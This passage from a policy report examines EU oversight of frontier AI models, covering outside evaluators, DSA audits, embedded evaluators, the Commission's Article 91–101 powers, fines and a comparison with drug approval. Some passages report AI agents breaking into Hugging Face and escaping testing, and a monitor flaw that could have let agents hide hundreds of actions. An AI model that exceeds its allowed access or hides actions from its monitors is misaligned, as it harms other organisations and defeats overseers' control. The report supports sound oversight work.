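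A notified body has the power that an evaluator under the Code lacks, but the maker normally chooses and pays it. Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have criticised the reliance on private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. To guard against this, a public accreditation body in each EU country checks and monitors the assessors. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body. Neither procedure has a record under the AI Act yet, because the rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

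The DSA comes closest to the Code because it also requires companies to assess systemic risks themselves. Hacker and colleagues note that the two overlap on harmful manipulation. The DSA's duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, a company covered by these duties assesses the systemic risks of its service, such as the spread of illegal content, and takes measures to reduce them. It then pays for an independent audit. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and recommends changes in the last two cases. The company has a month to report how it will carry out the recommendations or why it won't. It later publishes its risk assessment and the audit report.

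The DSA also limits the auditor's commercial ties. An auditor may not have provided the company with other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months after it. Its fee can't depend on the result, and it can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

There is little evidence on how well these audits work. The first reports came out in late 2024, and an opinion on whether a company complied with the law doesn't measure whether its users are safer. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, followed an investigation it had opened two years earlier, before the first audits were complete. The case shows that the Commission can act without an auditor's findings, but it is little evidence of the audits' quality. The law also doesn't specify how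 much risk may remain, so auditors, like outside evaluators under the Code, can judge whether a company's measures are reasonable but have no official limit to compare them with.

| Arrangement | Who checks from outside | Who chooses the checker | Can the checker prevent a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Appendix 3.5 | Evaluators, before release, unless an exemption applies | The provider | No |
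| Internal control | Nobody | Nobody | No |
| Notified body | The notified body, before release | Normally the maker | Yes, by refusing a certificate |
| Digital Services Act | An auditor, every year | The platform | No |

The Code therefore calls for more outside scrutiny of a frontier model than the AI Act requires for recruitment software. The criticism that providers certify themselves applies more to internal control than to the Code. But outsiders have far less power under the Code than under Annex VII, and Appendix 3.5, unlike the DSA, doesn't specify limits on commercial ties.

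### What experts expected from outside audits

The best-known evidence in favour of outside audits is a survey by Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, published eight months before the final Code. They drew up a list of measures from the literature, refined it after a workshop, and then asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors; harm to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and harmful bias and discrimination.

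Between 62% and 87% of the experts, depending on the risk, agreed that third-party audits before deployment would be effective, and 98% thought they were technically feasible. The survey defined an audit broadly, as an outside judgement on a model's safety or a contribution to such a judgement. The second part would cover evaluations under Appendix 3.5, which inform the provider's decision but do not determine it.

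The experts surveyed favoured outside scrutiny as one measure among many, but the survey gives much weaker support to the idea that outside audits are better than internal ones. Agreement was 70% to 86% for risk assessments before deployment, which the survey didn't require an outsider to do. The experts were also less sure about a third party setting limits that would halt development or deployment, with agreement between 51% and 78%.

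Uuk and colleagues chose the experts for their recognised contributions to the field. About 41% worked in universities, 40% in non-profits and only 8% in industry, which they acknowledge was underrepresented. The survey assumed that each measure would be a legal requirement, that companies would carry it out well, and that competent regulators would oversee it. Critics of the Code doubt these assumptions. The figures therefore show what these experts expected from well-run audits in 2024, but they can't show how much the audits reduce risk in practice.

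### The reply to the critics

Defenders of the Code distinguish self-assessment from self-regulation. A company that regulates itself can keep its results secret, refuse outside testers and drop its rules when they become inconvenient. A signatory also judges its own model, but it has to disclose its criteria and results to a regulator, bring in outside evaluators and risk a fine if it breaks the law. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes these evaluators as playing "a key role" in the assessment. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, welcomes outside evaluation in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* because it brings in expertise that a provider may lack and gives the public more reason to trust the results.

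This reply is convincing for a model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors. Such a model can't qualify as similarly safe, so the provider must either use outside evaluators or document that it failed to find any. The AI Office then receives any available reports from those evaluators along with the provider's own account.

Outside reviewers sometimes contradict the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. The risk report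 was voluntary, and METR could only publish its criticism. If an evaluator wrote the same thing in a report attached to a Model Report, the AI Office could demand an explanation from the provider.

The reply is weaker where an exemption applies. If a provider uses the "similarly safe" category or can't find evaluators, the AI Office has only the provider's own tests and its explanation for why there are no outside ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to "self-exclude" from outside assessment, but criticised that version of the Code for weakening other safeguards. How hard it is to self-exclude in practice depends on how closely officials examine the explanations.

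The reply also applies only to companies that follow the Code. Article 55 requires Meta, which refused to sign, to evaluate its models, but does not require it to use outside evaluators. The Commission could decide that Meta's methods are inadequate without them, but it would have to make that argument case by case.

Because providers choose their own evaluators, the think tank interface has proposed that the AI Office run an accreditation scheme to check evaluators' competence and independence, and that public grants help more of them enter the market. This would bring the Code closer to the system for notified bodies. With more accredited evaluators, it would also be harder for a provider to say that it couldn't find one. Providers would still choose among the accredited evaluators, unless the AI Office assigned evaluators itself.

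### Evaluators inside the companies

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident increased the pressure on AI companies to let outsiders see more than a finished model. Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same in response.

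A small trial had already taken place at OpenAI that summer. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact.

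Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay for this work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The DSA's rule on auditors deals with the same conflict of interest.

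In October Anthropic made a stronger arrangement with METR, described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public. This arrangement meets much of the pledge, but only for METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing part of a risk report, is in that tier.

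OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the blogger TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, set out what each will do:

- Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.
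- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's tests for whether models behave as intended. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

These terms fall short of employee-like access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they may speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.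 Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. TheZvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI had recently fired him, so he isn't neutral, but the published terms support his view that the company hasn't kept the promise so far.

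Embedded evaluators can examine what a test of a finished model may miss, such as how the company trained it, how staff use it internally and what has already gone wrong. But both pledges are voluntary, and each company decides how much access to give. Illinois, by contrast, has legislated for outside audits. The Code gives evaluators less access to the company than the pledges do, but firmer rights to publish. In its lowest tier, Anthropic insists on approving evaluators' publications. A signatory that did this with an evaluator it used for Appendix 3.5 would have difficulty reconciling it with the Code.

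## What the Commission can do if the provider's decision was wrong

Only the European Commission can enforce Article 55 against a provider that releases a model it should have held back. Article 88 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's current text, gives the Commission exclusive powers over providers of general-purpose models, and national authorities can only ask it to act. The Commission can demand information, test the model, request measures up to a recall, and impose fines.

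In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. The AI Office had been holding these dialogues for a year before the formal powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission may ask for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, or for anything else it needs to assess whether a provider complies. It can do this without evidence of a breach. Suppose Tarn, the invented company from the earlier sections, releases its model after a final test in which testers got round the safeguards once in 100 attempts. An official who thinks 100 attempts is too few could ask for the complete records and any later results.

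The Commission's request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act doesn't specify the length of the deadline. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can ask the Commission to send a request. Companies that build products on a model can also prompt one by filing a reasoned complaint. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has also opened a tool for whistleblowers.

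Under Article 91, the Commission can only request information the provider already has. If Tarn never ran a larger test, it has no results from one to hand over, and Article 91 doesn't clearly allow the Commission to order Tarn to run one.

### The Commission's own tests

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself when the information it received was insufficient to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

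*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand access to the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off logging so that it can't watch how they test. The provider has to meet the deadline in the Commission's decision and may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

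AI & Partners, a business association, objected to the employee-level access in the Commission's draft. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports the association's complaints that the standard varies from one provider to the next and that a provider cannot contest the terms before it has to comply. The final text kept employee-level access but required it to be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation.

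The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, whereas under the Code of Practice the provider picks its own evaluators. Before appointing experts, the Commission looks at their ties to AI companies, including any contracts in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert, giving reasons, but cannot veto the appointment.

With these powers, the Commission should no longer have to depend on providers' goodwill. In spring 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of what hackers might do with it. The Commission held several meetings with the company but still had no access in May, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). A spokesperson said the Commission would secure access "if needed" once its powers began.

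Even with access, the Commission needs people who can use it, and Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the supply of independent evaluators qualified to test frontier models as thin. The Act also doesn't specify how much risk is too much. If officials got round Tarn's safeguards in six of 100 attempts, they could show that Tarn had exceeded its own limit of two, but if they succeeded only twice, they would have to argue that the limit was too high.

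### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

Under Article 93, the Commission may request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the authorised representative;
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if the Commission's evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
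- restriction of the model's availability, withdrawal or recall.

The compliance clause in Article 93 leaves out Article 55, so the Commission can't use it to make a provider carry out a missing risk assessment. It would have to evaluate the model and request measures against a risk, request a restriction, or fine the provider for the breach. Recital 164 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, is broader and says that compliance with "the obligations" should be enforceable through such requests. A court might therefore read Article 93 generously, but a recital can't add Article 55 to the clause.

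Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the only condition is that the request be necessary and appropriate. On a literal reading, it could request a recall without evaluating the model first. But it would have trouble defending that in court, because the same article requires an evaluation and a substantiated concern even for a mild measure such as a better filter.

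The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests a measure. If Tarn offered to limit the most dangerous functions to vetted customers, the Commission could make that promise binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. If the Commission and the provider don't settle, Article 94 gives the provider the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks, Regulation 2019/1020. That law gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent cases.

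Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures, but compliance isn't voluntary, because Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring them. The Act gives officials no way to switch off a model themselves, however, so a recall works only if the provider carries it out.

The Act defines recall for AI systems but not for models. Recalling a system means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do the equivalent by cutting off access.

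### Whether the Commission can act before release

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission "can evaluate models before release". The Commission probably does not have a general power to do this.

Article 2(8) of the Act, which excludes pre-market testing, counts against such a power. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market from its definition of a general-purpose AI model, as quoted in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission seems to agree. In October 2026 one of its officials said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped from the test environment and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea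 avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

A provider that refused the Commission access to an unreleased model would have the stronger case on the text of the Act. Some duties begin before release, however, most clearly the duty to notify the Commission of a model that will pass the computing threshold. An official could ask a provider about such a model and argue that the power to evaluate it follows from the duty to notify.

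The Commission has more scope to block a model's release than to test the model beforehand. Article 5(3) of the European Commission's implementing regulation allows urgent interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". Making available includes the first supply of a model, so the Commission could ban a release as well as order a provider to stop supplying a model already on the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding, based on a first look at the evidence, that the provider has broken the Act.

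The second condition is hard to meet before release. Suppose Tarn notified the Commission of its training run on time and is still testing the model. It's hard to see which rule Tarn would have broken, even if officials were sure that it was about to make a terrible decision. If Tarn had instead hidden the training run, and a whistleblower revealed that the model could break into electricity networks, Tarn would have broken the duty to notify, and the Commission could order it not to release the model.

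A provider could also challenge the Commission's power to ban a model by interim order. The Commission adopted the implementing regulation under two articles of the Act, one about arrangements for evaluations and the other about procedures and safeguards for fines. Neither mentions banning a model. Disobeying an interim order is a ground for a fine under Article 101 only if the order also counts as a measure under Article 93. The Commission can claim an emergency power against a provider that already appears to be breaking the law, but it has no general right to inspect a model before release, and a provider doesn't have to wait while officials consider using that power.

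### Fines

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- breaks the relevant rules of the Act;
- fails to comply with a request for information, or answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- ignores a measure requested under Article 93;
- refuses access to a model for an evaluation.

The maximum depends on the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, *T*:

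maximum fine = max(€15 million, 0.03 × *T*)

The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. He also gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for ignoring a request for information or denying access. Article 101 has no such tier, and those figures appear in Article 99, where they apply to false information given to national authorities and notified bodies.

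Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The implementing regulation gives the provider at least 21 days to respond, up from 14 in the draft, and limits the response to 50 pages. The provider can also see the documents behind the findings, with confidential parts removed. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

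The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from when it ends. Each investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. These limits suit a careful investigation, but the Commission could impose a fine long after the model is obsolete. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally grow for as long as a company disobeys, but it has no clause that lets the Commission impose them.

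### When a fine outweighs an early release

These figures are invented. Tarn has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, so its maximum fine is €600 million. It could release its model three weeks early by skipping its last round of tests, which would breach Article 55. Tarn makes €30 million in profit for each week the model is on the market, so it would gain €90 million.

If Tarn cares only about money, the fine deters it when

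*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of a fine, *F* is its size and *G* is the gain from releasing early. With the maximum fine, *p* has to exceed 90/600, or 15%. The Commission may impose less than the maximum, however, and may take years. The table shows how likely a fine would have to be, treating money as worth 10% less for each year of delay (dividing by 1.1 each year).

| Size of the fine | Tarn pays at once | Tarn pays after three years |
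|---|---|---|
| €600 million | 15% | 20% |
| €200 million | 45% | 60% |

The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act suggests that Tarn shouldn't expect the maximum fine or a quick decision. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counts more than a dozen proceedings since 2023 and 20 preliminary findings of a breach. Only three companies had received fines, of €120 million, €200 million and €550 million. Some cases are still open and others end in concessions, as one against Facebook and Instagram did, so the chance of a fine isn't simply three in 20. The Commission tells critics who find it hesitant that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services more than fines.

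A forced withdrawal could worry Tarn more than a fine. If €10 million of its weekly profit comes from the EU, losing that market for 26 weeks would cost €260 million, and the loss would begin immediately. A 35% chance of that loss would be enough to cancel the gain from an early release, even without a fine.

Young companies are harder to deter with fines. A provider with a turnover of €300 million faces a maximum fine of €15 million. If its new model earns more than €5 million a week, releasing it three weeks early is profitable even if the provider is certain to receive the maximum fine. This calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and any wish among its leaders to avoid causing a disaster, all of which favour waiting.

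### The first formal requests

Mätzler dates the AI Office's first requests for information to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU.

The requests fell into two groups. The first covered safety and security, including independent external evaluation and how providers monitor their models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Mondaq reports that its vice-president Virkkunen confirmed they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second covered copyright and summaries of training data, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published those summaries and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

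The August requests were binding, even though the documents were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, answering a simple request is voluntary for certain AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, and only a request by formal decision compels an answer. That distinction doesn't exist for models. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so.

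On 11 September, after several incidents in which OpenAI's agents had got into other organisations' systems, a journalist asked the Commission what it could do. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. Cornelißen thinks a recall is unlikely but no longer unthinkable. At that point the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request.

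Punto Informatico reported that after Virkkunen convened the scientific panel on 9 October, the AI Office followed the panel's advice and asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, outside evaluation and monitoring. IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查*, a Chinese news report of 15 October, says that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary explanations insufficient. It says the case was still at the evidence-gathering stage, with no finding of a breach and no fine.

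The Commission had announced this sequence, with dialogue first and formal powers if dialogue fails. It reached the first formal power on the list about three months after the July attack on Hugging Face. The case may test the limits of the Act, because the models were still in testing when they escaped. The Commission holds that the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market, and Punto Informatico expects that this reading could lead to the Commission's first court battles with the companies.

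### Staff and the call for early enforcement

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that 34 of them worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had proposed another 38 posts for its new enforcement tasks, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

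The July 2026 amendment also put this office in charge of many AI systems that come from the same company as their underlying model or form part of very large online platforms. Its officials must read every Framework and Model Report submitted under the Code as well.

Shortly before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society organisations wrote to Virkkunen and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, urging them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the regime's credibility depended on penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She said about 35 people were working on enforcement, and she wanted them to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, without waiting for a major incident.

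The AI Office has done part of what Touzet asked for. It sent formal questions within weeks and reached the leading developers by October. But in August it also sent requests to more than 30 companies about training data and copyright, and it opened its inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic only after the kind of incident that Touzet didn't want it to wait for.

### Whether a recall power can replace a gate

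A provider that expects officials to pull a careless release has a reason to be careful beforehand. On this argument, the power to recall a model achieves much of what a deployment gate would, without delaying careful providers. Experience with the Digital Services Act offers some support. Christoph writes that platforms that might have treated that law as a formality changed their approach when they saw the Commission demanding information and publishing preliminary findings, even though it fined nobody in the first year.

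Something similar may be happening with AI models. Anthropic had not given the Commission access to Mythos by May 2026, but by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. The new powers may have helped, but so may the summer's incidents, which gave both companies other reasons to cooperate. ENISA is also separate from the AI Office. The change is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the threat of a recall makes companies release models more carefully.

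The argument works best for a model that runs only on the provider's servers. The provider can cut off EU users in a day, and harm that builds up slowly, such as large-scale manipulation, may still be limited by then. The argument is much weaker for a model that helps someone design a weapon in the first week after release. A recall under the AI Act also covers only the EU market, so an attacker elsewhere could keep using the model against European targets.

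Article 93 applies to models with published weights as it does to any other. But a recall of such a model achieves very little, because no one has full control of it once the weights are published. The provider can take down its own download page and ask other sites to do the same, but people who have already copied the files can keep running them, remove the safeguards and pass them on. The Commission could fine the provider afterwards, which might make the next company more cautious but wouldn't recover the copies.

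If a model needed approval before release, a regulator could stop it by doing nothing. Under Article 93, the Commission, with a few dozen specialists, has to notice the problem, gather the evidence and defend its decision in court while the model remains on sale. The longer this takes, the more businesses depend on the model, and their protests would make a late recall harder than an early one. Cornelißen already advises companies to treat the loss of a model in the EU as a separate project risk and to try out a substitute.

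Finally, most of the companies concerned are American. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission had imposed the fine despite months of criticism from his administration, so trade pressure doesn't always stop it. But recalling an American company's leading model would be a larger step, and officials could avoid it by continuing the dialogue. If the Act had an approval step, they would face the same pressure, but to give in they would have to sign an approval.

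## How drug approval works and which parts would carry over to AI models

People who propose a deployment gate for AI often point to medicines, which companies can sell only with a regulator's approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives that approval. In the EU, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses most innovative medicines, and the European Commission then decides whether to authorise them. The Commission makes that decision before a medicine goes on sale, but under Article 55 it generally reviews an AI provider's release decision afterwards.

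### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Before giving a new drug to people, a company tests it in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials. The FDA decides whether the drug is safe enough to test on people (Pew Charitable Trusts, *From Lab Bench to Bedside*, 2014). If the agency hasn't objected within 30 days, the company may begin. An ethics board also has to review the plan.

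Human trials normally have three phases. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, gives their usual size and length:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 100 | Several months | To find a safe dose |
| 2 | Up to several hundred people with the condition | Up to two years | To see whether the drug works and what side effects it has |
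| 3 | Up to 3,000 | One to four years | To confirm that it works and find rarer side effects |

Each phase exposes more people to the drug than the last, so the company can find common dangers while few people are taking it. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, Phase 3 provides most of the safety data, and about 25–30% of drugs move on from it.

If the results are good, the company sends the FDA a dossier of evidence. Specialist staff review it, may inspect the company's records and sites, and sometimes consult an outside committee. The FDA then approves the drug or asks for more evidence. It aims to decide most applications for new kinds of drug within ten months of accepting them for review, or six months for priority drugs. After approval, the FDA collects reports of harmful effects. It can require further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

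In the EU, national authorities and ethics committees authorise the trials. The EMA's scientific committee has up to 210 days to assess an application to sell the drug, not counting pauses while the company answers questions. The Commission then makes a decision that applies throughout the EU.

Developing a drug takes about 8.5 years on average, from early laboratory work to approval, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *Drug Approval Process*. For each drug approved, 5,000 to 10,000 compounds fail, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. Companies abandon most of these during research, long before a regulator would decide whether to allow their sale.

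### What makes it a gate

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has written a history of drug regulation at the FDA. His *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a preliminary draft that he asks readers to cite with caution, defines approval regulation as compulsory experiments combined with a veto. The regulator makes a company experiment on its product before selling it, then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. A veto alone is much less demanding, since many governments make businesses fill in a form or pay a fee before they open.

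The drug company and the FDA agree on the endpoints before a trial begins. These are the outcomes the trial measures, such as the share of patients still alive after five years. Tarn, the invented AI company from the earlier sections, chose its own limit on successful attacks and could have raised it shortly before release. A drug company that wanted to change its endpoint after seeing bad results would have to persuade the FDA before it could sell the drug.

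The company must also prove that its drug is safe and effective. If the evidence is unclear, the drug stays off the market. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, by contrast, a model stays on the market while the Commission gathers evidence against it.

Carpenter identifies two ways the veto changes companies' behaviour long before the regulator uses it. First, the regulator has a higher standard than the company, so the company runs more experiments than it otherwise would. Second, drug companies make most of their profit from their newest products, so even a successful company has a reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug.

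The FDA has less influence once a drug is on sale. Carpenter cites a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. For drugs approved between 2013 and 2016, more than seven in ten commitments and reports were late by the end of 2020. This is a bad sign for Article 55, under which officials do most of their work after release. The comparison isn't exact, because those drugs had already passed a review and the Commission can back its demands to AI providers with fines.

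American drug law also began without an approval step. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but companies didn't need permission to sell them. In 1937 a medicine containing an untested toxic solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962 it also began requiring proof that drugs worked, after thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects abroad. Like the 1906 law, the Commission's power to recall a model applies after the product is on the market, but Article 55 also requires providers to test their models, which the 1906 law didn't require of drug makers.

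### Which parts fit a general-purpose model

The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that regulators approve general-purpose models before release, with further approval for some high-risk applications. It bases much of its argument on the FDA's rules for the riskiest medical devices, including software, and finds that general-purpose models are at least as complex as those devices and potentially as dangerous. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, an American research group, instead finds that review before sale suits finished applications better than the models they are built on, though it considers such review the FDA's strongest power.

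AI Now's main reason is that general-purpose models, unlike drugs, have no intended use. A company applies to sell a drug for a particular condition, and the regulator judges the drug for that use. The provider of a general-purpose model can't list everything people will do with it. A regulator could much more easily judge a program that reads X-rays, by comparing its answers with radiologists' answers.

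But reviewing only applications would miss an attacker who uses the model directly. Because a model comes with no list of uses, a regulator could work from a list of harms instead, as the Code of Practice already does with its four compulsory risks. Its approval would then cover only those risks, which is much narrower than declaring the model safe.

Finding an endpoint is harder. Doctors know what liver damage looks like, can count the cases and know how patients usually fare afterwards. Carpenter uses a simple model from insurance to explain why this matters. The total harm up to time *t* is

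*X*(*t*) = *Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*ₙ

where *n* is the number of harmful events so far and each *Y* is the cost of one event. Suppose a drug seriously damages the liver of one patient in 10,000, at a cost of €200,000 each time. Among a million patients, a regulator can expect about 100 cases costing €20 million, and can compare this with the drug's benefits. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, there is no record of past events from which to estimate either the number or the cost.

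Carpenter adds that some harms may be ones nobody has imagined, so officials can't list every harm and assign each a probability. He suggests that people and AI models write detailed stories about what could go wrong, which he calls "speculative pathology". He also warns against banning a model just because someone has imagined a disaster. The Code already requires providers to write scenarios for each systemic risk, though each provider writes its own.

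When the outcome that matters takes too long to measure, drug regulators often accept a substitute (a surrogate endpoint). The FDA may approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Carpenter thinks that tests of how easily people can get round a model's safeguards might serve the same purpose, and Tarn's limit on successful attacks is a measure of this kind. Even in medicine, researchers disagree about whether drugs approved this way deliver the expected benefits. Doctors can later check how long the patients lived, but AI providers have no similar record linking test results to real-world harm.

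An AI company can partly copy the phases of a drug trial by releasing a model first to its own testers, then to vetted users and finally to the public. Interviewed in *An FDA for AI?* (Hendrix, 2023), Connor Dunlop, a co-author of *Safe before sale*, favoured a slower rollout with early access for researchers over learning from tests on the general public. But vetted users are less representative of later users than trial patients are of later patients, because vetting is meant to exclude the criminals who may later use the model. Unlike trial volunteers, the victims of a cyberattack also haven't agreed to take the risk.

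Testers can imitate attackers. Carpenter compares this to bank stress tests, which regulators require in order to find the point at which a bank fails. He knows of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a product's release, so an AI regulator would have to decide for itself which results should permit a release.

A drug also stays the same from patient to patient, so the regulator can combine trial results from thousands of people. AI providers, by contrast, keep changing their models after release, and customers can cheaply retrain some models for their own purposes. Carpenter points out that a regulator will have too little time for each variant if it reviews them all, and may miss a dangerous variant if it reviews only a few.

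The FDA has a partial solution for medical software. A maker can submit a plan of future changes with its application, and then make those changes without a new approval. This could work for a provider's own updates, but not for changes made by people who have downloaded a model's weights.

The FDA also has a faster procedure for medical devices that resemble ones already on sale. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that reviews of this procedure found "predicate creep", in which each new device resembled the one before it, but over several generations the devices drifted away from the original approved use. The Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models allows the same kind of comparison, which gives some reason to expect that small changes to AI models will add up too.

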